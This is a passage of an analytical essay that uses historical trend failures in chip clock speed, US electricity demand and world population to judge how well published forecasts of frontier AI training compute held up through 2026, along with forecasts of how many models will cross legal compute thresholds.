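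Forecasters who extrapolated growth in energy demand had some reason to trust the trend. For many years before 1973, demand outran one forecast after another because forecasters doubted that such fast growth could continue (Barnes 1992, *OIES Review of Long Term Energy Demand*). But some analysts extended trend lines without checking where they led. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey 2002) gives the example of Chauncey Starr, an energy analyst who expected the share of energy used to make electricity to keep growing by 2.6% a year and reach 50% in 2000. At that rate, the share would reach 100%, the maximum possible, in 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

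In late 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, energy prices jumped, and electricity sales fell for the first time since the Great Depression. Utility executives thought the drop was temporary, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *What if Elasticity is Changing?* (2017). But demand grew by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. After ten years, demand growing at 7.1% a year would be about 50% higher than demand growing at 2.6%.

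Utilities lowered their forecasts gradually. The table shows the expected yearly growth in peak demand in the slowest- and fastest-growing regions. The figures come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study for the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency.

| Year of forecast | Period covered | Slowest region | Fastest region |
|---|---|---|---|
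| 1972 | 1973 to 1978 | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| 1975 | 1976 to 1985 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| 1978 | 1979 to 1988 | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 1981 | 1982 to 1991 | 1.8% | 4.2% |

In 1975, two years after the embargo, even the lowest regional forecast of demand growth was well above the national growth rate of the period. Forecasters eventually overcorrected. According to figures from NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, ten-year forecasts had fallen to about 2% a year by the late 1980s, and demand then began to exceed them.

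A large power plant takes years to build, so mistakes about demand were expensive. By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 nuclear units, which made up 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. They cited lower forecasts of demand for 52 of the units, difficulty in raising money for 44 and changing regulations for 38, often giving several reasons for one unit. EIA cautions that these were not necessarily the real reasons. The cost of building nuclear plants had also risen more than fivefold after adjusting for inflation, so utilities would probably have cancelled some units even if demand had stayed on trend. Despite the cancellations, spare generating capacity at peak demand rose from 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

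Higher prices explain much of the slowdown. Electricity had become cheaper for 20 years, after allowing for inflation, but from 1970 to 1982 its real price rose by about 4% a year. Economists measure the response to price by its elasticity, the percentage change in demand that eventually follows a 1% rise in price. Asbury, in *The Econometric Approach to Electricity Supply and Demand*, a review from May 1974, cites several estimates of about −1.25 and one of −0.86. Taking the old growth rate and adding the price rise gives

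1.071 × 1.04^(−1.25) = 1.02,

or growth of 2% a year. With an elasticity of −0.86 the result is 3.5%, and the actual rate of 2.6% lies between the two. The agreement is partly luck. The calculation ignores the slower economy and the fact that falling prices had helped to produce the 7.1%, both of which should lower the result. It also ignores the years that customers take to replace their appliances, which should raise it.

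Operating costs stopped falling around 1970, so someone who understood the role of prices could have expected slower growth before the embargo. Asbury expected real costs to rise and thought the old relation between price and consumption was unlikely to last, but judged that no existing model could predict future consumption. The number of customers who already owned the appliances that drove demand was another useful clue. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly forecast slower growth, partly because nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Craig and colleagues point out that this argument could have failed if people had built larger houses or kept them cooler.

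Other forecasters knew that prices mattered and could predict the direction of the change, but could not reliably estimate its size. In 1979 Hudson and Jorgenson used an economic model to forecast American energy use in 2000. The oil and electricity prices they assumed turned out to be about right, but their forecast was more than 60% too high because the model did not account for how far technology would reduce the energy the economy needed. Craig and colleagues also cite a study of utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which found that economic models did no better than trend lines and judgement.

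### World population

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and it reached infinity on the date in the title.

The curve was hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that a larger population cooperates better and develops more technology, so its growth rate rises with its size. For a population N they wrote

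dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k),

which has the solution

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where a, k and K are constants and t₀ is doomsday. The fit gave k = 0.99, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and t₀ = 2026.87. Because k is so close to 1, 1/N falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at t₀. Each doubling takes about half the time left until doomsday, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

The curve fitted very well, with a typical error of 7% over nearly 2,000 years, and the stated uncertainty in the date of doomsday was only 5.5 years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins, like a bootstrap interval, don't account for the chance that the trend itself will change.

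The paper was partly a joke, but its serious point, according to Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), was that something fundamental had to change before 2026. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that society hold its population steady, which would mean reducing the average family to just over two children.

For three decades, world population was above the fitted curve. Umpleby titled a 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The next table compares the fitted curve with United Nations estimates.

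| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1985 | 4.5 billion | 4.9 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | 1.0% |

UN projections put the world population at about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026. The growth rate had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper. The theory required the growth rate to keep rising, so the process behind the curve had failed about 30 years before the population fell below it. Few people noticed, because growth in the 1960s was faster than the curve implied, and the resulting lead took decades to disappear. In 1985 the population was still 8% above the curve, although its growth rate was a quarter lower than the theory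 required.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. That is close to the family size von Foerster and colleagues had thought necessary, though most of the world reached it without a central plan. Birth rates fell early and far in rich countries with plenty of food, which fits poorly with the suggestion in *End of the world in 2026?* that the model failed because it left out finite resources.

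Demographers had good reason to expect the slowdown. In Europe and North America, birth rates had fallen over the long run as more children survived and more people went to school and moved to cities. Demographers could not say when poorer countries would follow, but in the late 1950s the UN projected population from births and deaths by age group. Its middle estimate for 2000, about 6.3 billion, was within 3% of the actual figure, while the fitted curve was about 14% too high.

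### How the three trends ended

| Trend | Growth before | Growth after | Main cause of the change | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | doubling every 2 to 3 years | about 1% a year | physical limit | rising heat, known by 2001 |
| US electricity demand | about 7% a year | 2.6% a year | higher prices | costs stopped falling around 1970 |
| World population | rising to about 2% a year | falling to below 1% a year | smaller families | growth rate peaked in the 1960s |

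The causes overlap. Clock speed met a physical limit only because customers wanted chips that an ordinary fan could cool. Growth in electricity demand slowed partly because households already owned most of the appliances they wanted. EIA gives this as one reason growth never recovered, and by about 2013 demand was growing by less than 1% a year.

Clock speed and electricity were both growing as fast as ever shortly before they slowed, so the fitted series gave almost no warning. The useful evidence was in related quantities, such as the heat a chip produced or the cost of generating power. The population data did show a warning, but seeing it required looking at the growth rate as well as the total. A forecaster of training compute should therefore watch chip prices, electricity supply and developers' revenue, and should check whether recent growth still matches the long-run rate, even if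 the latest models are close to the fitted trend line.

The electricity case also shows how slowly people give up a trend after it has broken. A fall in growth in any single year may be a temporary shock, in which case it is sensible to extend the old trend from the lower starting point, as Farmer and Lafond's rule does. But if growth has permanently slowed, the forecaster overestimates it every year until enough low values have entered the average.

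Some trends survive because people replace each technology that reaches its limit. Slides from a talk by Gordon Moore (2003) list changes that chip makers had already made to keep transistors shrinking, such as stretching the silicon so that current flows through it more easily. They also list later options, including a different insulating material. The Shape of Code dates both manufacturers' adoption of such a material and the end of Dennard scaling to 2007.

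If each new material or design allows one more doubling, the growth rate depends on how often a new one is ready. A new one every two years gives growth of 41% a year, and one every four years gives 19%. A trend of this kind can slow gradually without any single failure, and it ends only when engineers run out of new materials and designs.

Forecasters who know about a limit can easily overlook substitutes for whatever is limited. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study, predicted economic and ecological collapse as resources ran out. Craig and colleagues report that the tendency to collapse disappeared once analysts added innovation and resource substitution to the models. Similarly, someone who knew in 2001 that clock speed was about to stop rising might have wrongly concluded that computers would stop improving.

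A trend with many sources of growth can still stop if they all depend on the same thing. Electricity demand came from millions of households and factories that used power in many different ways, but higher prices affected nearly all of them at once. AI developers can make up for slower progress in chips by buying more chips or training for longer, but both cost more money, so neither can make up for a shortage of it.

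### Why famous failures give no failure rate

These three trends are well known because they failed, and trends that continue seldom get a retrospective, so these examples cannot show how often exponential fits fail. Even if only one exponential trend in a hundred had ever broken, there would still be three to list here. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many similar fits people made and how many of those held.

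Collecting more failed forecasts adds little evidence if they all failed for the same reason. Craig and colleagues reproduce a chart of forecasts from the 1970s for American energy use in 2000, simplified from a review of dozens, and nearly all of them were too high. The forecasts all concerned the same quantity in the same country, and they were wrong because of the same improvements in efficiency, so they are closer to one failure than to dozens of independent ones.

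How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the year it is checked. In the early 1950s the United Nations forecast world electricity demand for 1975 and 2000. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the forecast was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000. An American study from 1963 underestimated the growth of energy use in the 1960s and missed the slowdown of the 1970s, but was almost exactly right for 1980 because the two errors cancelled out. Anyone reviewing energy forecasts in 1972 would have concluded that the usual mistake was to expect slower growth than the exponential trend.

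Estimating a failure rate requires a set of trends chosen without knowing how they ended. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts come closer to meeting this requirement, although their choice of technologies also relied partly on hindsight.

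## Forecasts of AI training compute compared with what followed

Researchers have published only a handful of major forecasts of training compute, few enough to check each one instead of picking out the failures. These forecasts are not independent tests, because nearly all of them concern the same few training runs.

Most of the compute figures used to check these forecasts are themselves estimates. Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) gives a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. A forecast that differs from the central estimate by less than a factor of two may therefore be right.

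### OpenAI's trend line from 2018

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez plotted the training compute of 15 systems, from AlexNet to DeepMind's game-playing programs. They chose well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time, and aimed to estimate each figure to within a factor of two or three. The fitted trend doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5 times a year.

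They gave no date for the trend to end. They expected cost to limit the growth eventually, but the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more definite. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), he told a US House committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology.

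To score the line, one needs its height as well as its slope. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put it at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the line stood at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 came out 33.5 months later, when the line had reached

1.7 × 10^24 × 2^(33.5/3.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

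Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line was too high by a factor of 80. The next table extends the line to Grok 4.

| Date | OpenAI's line | Largest known run | Line too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 (GPT-3) | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5× |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 80× |
| July 2025 (Grok 4) | 4.7 × 10^29 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 900× |

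The extrapolated line was already 5.5 times too high when GPT-3 appeared, and it then grew too fast, which added a further factor of about 14.5 by the time GPT-4 came out. The error looks smaller when measured in time, since the line reached GPT-4's level in about May 2021, some 21 months before the model's release.

A forecaster who started from the latest record instead of the fitted line would have been much further off. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Extrapolating from there at 11.5 times a year gives 9 × 10^28 FLOP at GPT-4's release, which is 4,500 times too high.

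Brockman's forecast also clearly failed. Five years of growth at OpenAI's rate would have multiplied the compute used in the largest training run by about 200,000. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, that compute grew by a factor of about 125.

Growth in training compute slowed around 2018, and by 2021 Lyzhov had shown in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the fitted trend no longer predicted it. But training compute kept growing, and GPT-4 used more than 60 times as much as GPT-3.

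### Early arguments from cost

Two months after OpenAI's post, Ryan Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to stay on the line. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in the post as first published, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. At that rate compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The price of computation had been falling by an order of magnitude every 4 to 12 years, or 0.08 to 0.25 a year, so the cost of the largest run would rise by

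1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78 to 1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95 orders of magnitude a year.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. A private company could spend perhaps $20 billion at most on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. A government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, the same share that the Manhattan Project had cost. At those rates, spending would grow from $10 million to $20 billion, or by 3.3 orders of magnitude, in 3.5 to 4.2 years and reach the government limit about a year later.

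Carey's own ranges are a few months longer, at up to 4.5 years for companies and 5 to 6 for governments. This is because the footnotes use 0.97, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, instead of 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. The error has little effect on the conclusion that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. The upper end allowed for new hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper.

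Carey was right that the trend could not last, but cost limits of this size did not end it. OpenAI completed GPT-4's final training run in 2022, about when Carey expected companies to reach their $20 billion limit. Scharre uses an estimate of $50 million for that run, which is 1/400 of the limit. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds and warned that growth might stop earlier, for example if AI research proved less useful than expected.

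Lohn and Musser, at Georgetown's CSET, repeated the exercise in January 2022 using Google's cloud prices of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. The trend line implied a run of just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, costing more than $450 million. If the trend continued, a run would cost $13.25 billion by May 2023, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and more than American GDP in June 2026. They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, and thought it might already have broken.

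Their date was not very sensitive to their assumptions. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years instead of staying constant, the run that cost as much as GDP would arrive in May 2027, only 11 months later. They made a similar calculation for chips. By December 2025, one model on the line would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and a tenfold error in their count of chips would move the date by only a year. In general, if a limit is k times higher than assumed and growth is g times a year, the trend reaches it later by

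ln k / ln g years.

If the estimated limit on training compute is wrong by a factor of 10, the predicted end of the trend shifts by 0.94 years at OpenAI's growth rate of 11.5x per year, 1.4 years at 5x, and 1.9 years at 3.3x. The faster a trend grows, the less an error in the estimated limit changes the date by which it must end.

Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow after the break, not stop, but they gave no new rate. They did estimate the training compute of one future model, GPT-4, which they defined as a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters. They calculated that it would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is within a factor of two of the current estimate, but partly by luck. According to leaked figures that Scharre cites, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, a tenth of what they assumed, and used a mixture-of-experts design.

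They were less careful about the trend. They write in their introduction that the 3.4-month doubling continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that trend predicted.

An earlier forecast, which assumed that growth in spending would taper as the amounts became larger, did better. Scharre reports that in 2020 Ajeya Cotra expected training costs in 2025 to be between $300 million and about $1 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. Cotra's forecast did not depend on knowing which company would do the training, but it is only one success.

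### Epoch AI's test from GPT-3

In May 2024, Epoch AI tested its estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year by projecting from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The table also shows the two growth rates Epoch AI found using only data from before GPT-3.

| Growth per year | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2×, notable models before GPT-3 | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
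| 4× | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 5× | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6.9×, frontier models before GPT-3 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Estimated compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

The middle rows bracket both outcomes, but their rates partly reflect those outcomes, so the outer rows are closer to real forecasts. In 2020, someone predicting the largest run would naturally have chosen the frontier rate of 6.9, which overshoots GPT-4's compute by a factor of about 3 and Gemini Ultra's by a factor of more than 5. OpenAI's rate overshoots GPT-4's compute by a factor of 14 from the same starting point.

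Even the outer rows involve some hindsight, because Epoch AI adopted its top-ten definition of a frontier model only in 2024, and that definition gives noticeably faster growth than the old one.

Growth rates published before GPT-4's release provide a cleaner test. In early 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a doubling time of 5.6 months for all models since 2010 and 9.9 months for the unusually large models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 with the 5.6-month doubling time gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date, almost exactly the current estimate. The 9.9-month doubling time gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of more than 6.

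The 5.6-month rate succeeded, which is good evidence that a plain fit can work over three years. But a forecaster in 2022 had an obvious reason to choose the other rate, because it described the largest models and GPT-4 was going to be one of them.

### The largest models and the most capable ones

From 2023 on, the largest models were often no longer the most capable. The compute estimates in the next table come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, except the estimate for Grok 4. The last column shows how much larger than GPT-4 a model released on the same date would have been if training compute had grown fivefold each year.

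| Model | Released | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.8× | 7× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.6× | 23× |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 22× | 22× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 24× | 42× |

Grok 3 was almost exactly on the trend, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a week later, used about a fourteenth as much compute. Most leading models were also well below the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied training compute by 56 over that period.

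The extra compute also did not guarantee a better model. Transformer notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The trend in the largest runs held up reasonably well until mid-2025, but this depended heavily on xAI. The evidence from OpenAI is unclear. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from the model's benchmark scores. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end would put GPT-4.5 on the trend, and even the lower end is nearly twice the figure in the list.

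The method behind the lower figure is a general weakness of the list. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from the compute other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. On models whose compute Epoch AI knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method probably far underestimated the compute for GPT-4.5, whose scores were disappointing for its size. It would tend to overestimate compute for later models with better algorithms, so the gap between the largest models and the most capable ones may be wider than the table shows.

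From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, training compute grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so extrapolating the frontier trend past 2023 would have poorly predicted the compute used to train the best available model.

### GPT-5 and the forecast for GPT-6

Extrapolating from a single company's models failed more clearly. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's fit to the five flagship models, with compute growing 10.9 times a year, gives an even higher figure of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by GPT-5's release in August 2025. Instead, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier.

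Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until then, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. At that rate, a developer could spend about $22 million to match a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

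This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that doing so would have taken more experiments, more specialised training data and more time than OpenAI had while Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Chips were also scarce. Transformer estimates that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have needed 800,000 H100s for months, more than OpenAI had at the start of 2025.

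The account is plausible, but outside analysts wrote it after the event, and it covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Epoch AI used the same reasoning to predict that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon match pre-training compute, and that developers could not keep scaling it up after that without greatly increasing total training compute. Unlike OpenAI's trend line, this forecast is based on a mechanism that explains why the earlier trend should resume. Epoch AI also named obstacles that could prevent this, such as a shortage of good training tasks.

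The forecast can't be scored yet. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and Epoch AI tested one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. But Epoch AI's recent publications and its summary of key findings give no compute estimate for any of these models. Even a rough estimate might not be enough to score the forecast, because the range for GPT-4.5 spans a factor of nearly five. An estimate of 4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6, for example, would fall inside that range.

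### From Grok 4 to December 2026

Epoch AI still gave growth of 5 times a year for frontier language models in November 2026. If the largest run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would now be

5 × 10^26 × 5^1.41 ≈ 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP,

where 1.41 is the number of years from July 2025 to early December 2026. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, 4 and 6 times a year, the result is 3.5 × 10^27 and 6.3 × 10^27.

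The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is still Grok 4. The summary dates from September 2026 or later, because it lists the dataset announced that month in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The largest known run therefore used about a tenth of the compute that the trend implies, a gap too large to explain by an error in the estimate for Grok 4. If no developer has trained a larger model, the compute used in the largest run has grown by an average of only 2.3 times a year since GPT-4's release and 3.1 times a year since GPT-3's.

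But a larger model may exist. Developers have become more secretive, and Anthropic's recent disclosure covered only "most" of its 2026 models. A training run as large as the trend predicts, 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, would also have become practical only recently. In December 2025, the largest data centre could complete just over 20 training runs of GPT-4's size each month (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The predicted run equals about 230 GPT-4 runs and would have taken that site nearly a year. Colossus 2 could now finish it in about 100 days, but developers usually release a model months after training it, so a run that ended this autumn might not be public until 2027.

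A long gap between records doesn't prove that growth has ended, either. Grok 4 has held the record for 17 months, but AlphaGo Zero held it for more than two and a half years, if the compute for its simulated games is counted. GPT-3 then broke the record with less than twice as much compute.

One forecast based on knowledge of the industry has so far been more accurate than extrapolating the trend. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, because companies needed their chips to serve users and run experiments. If training compute had grown 5 times a year from Grok 4's level, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP in December 2025. His forecast covers only pre-training, so a model's total training compute could exceed 10^27 FLOP without contradicting it.

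### Projections with cost and hardware limits

Scharre's March 2024 report gives a plain extrapolation and a version with limits. Both start from GPT-4, which Scharre dates to 2022, when OpenAI finished training it. In the plain version, compute doubles every 7.0 months, a factor of 3.3 a year, and cost doubles every 9.7 months.

In the other version, cost growth slows as costs rise, with the doubling time lengthening by 1.5 months each year, and chips stop improving between 2027 and 2035. Scharre calls the 1.5-month figure arbitrary and doesn't present either version as a prediction.

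| Year | Plain extrapolation | With cost and hardware limits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 |
| 2027 | 8.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 |
| 2030 | 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP | 15 |

Both projections for 2024 were too high. The largest model released that year used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth or less of either figure. For 2025, the plain version implies 7 × 10^26 FLOP and interpolating the limited version gives between 4 and 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 came close to both. Because large runs arrive irregularly, a forecast can look poor one year and good the next without any change in the underlying trend.

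By 2026 the two versions are far enough apart to compare with the other forecasts.

| Forecast | Value for 2026 | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's line from 2018 | 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP | about 30,000× |
| GPT-3, growing 5× a year | 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP | 22× |
| Grok 4, growing 5× a year | 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 10× |
| GPT-3, growing 4× a year | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5× |
| Scharre, plain | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5× |
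| Scharre, with limits | about 1 × 10^27 FLOP | 2× |

Every forecast exceeds the compute of the largest known training run, and Scharre's version with limits is the closest. Undisclosed runs could change this ranking. If a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the most accurate forecasts would be Scharre's version without limits and the extrapolation from GPT-3 at 4 times a year, while the version with limits would be too low by a factor of three. OpenAI's trend line would be far off in either case.

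### Forecasts of how many models will pass legal thresholds

Limits also affect forecasts of how many models will be covered by laws that use compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts from the total compute available for AI instead of the largest training run. It assumes that this total will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and that developers will use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, then 30% in 2027 and 2028 as serving users and running experiments take up more. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, with the largest run taking between 5% and 50%.

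The table shows their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals.

| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 3 (0 to 8) |
| 10^29 FLOP | 0 | 0 |

The last row conflicts with plain extrapolation. Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 would lead to a training run of 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028, but Kumar and Manning expect no model above 10^29 FLOP, even at the top of their interval. Much of the difference comes from slower growth in total training compute. Under their assumptions, the compute for training all released models grows about 210-fold from 2024 to 2028, whereas growth of 5 times a year would be 625-fold.

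The counts rise quickly because the legal thresholds are fixed while models get larger. Kumar and Manning also forecast how many new models each year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their median forecast stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, so a threshold defined that way would cover a fairly steady number of models, although the forecast interval for 2028 is wide, from 7 to 35.

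Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. As with Epoch AI's test from GPT-3, the data used to fit the model included the test years. The limited evidence since then is consistent with their forecast of 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2025. Epoch AI had identified 33 by the middle of that year.

A month after their paper, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar central forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off after disappointing progress, gives about 10, and its aggressive scenario about 80. By 2030 the three scenarios range from 61 to 528 models. Epoch AI had drafted higher investment figures, but lowered them after finding that the projected training runs would together need an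 unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

Nobody has yet published a full count of 2026 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Both forecasts assume that many developers will keep training models close in size to the largest, as they did in the past. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26 FLOP. If others did the same, the number above that threshold could be nearer to 10 than to 30, even if the largest run is on trend.
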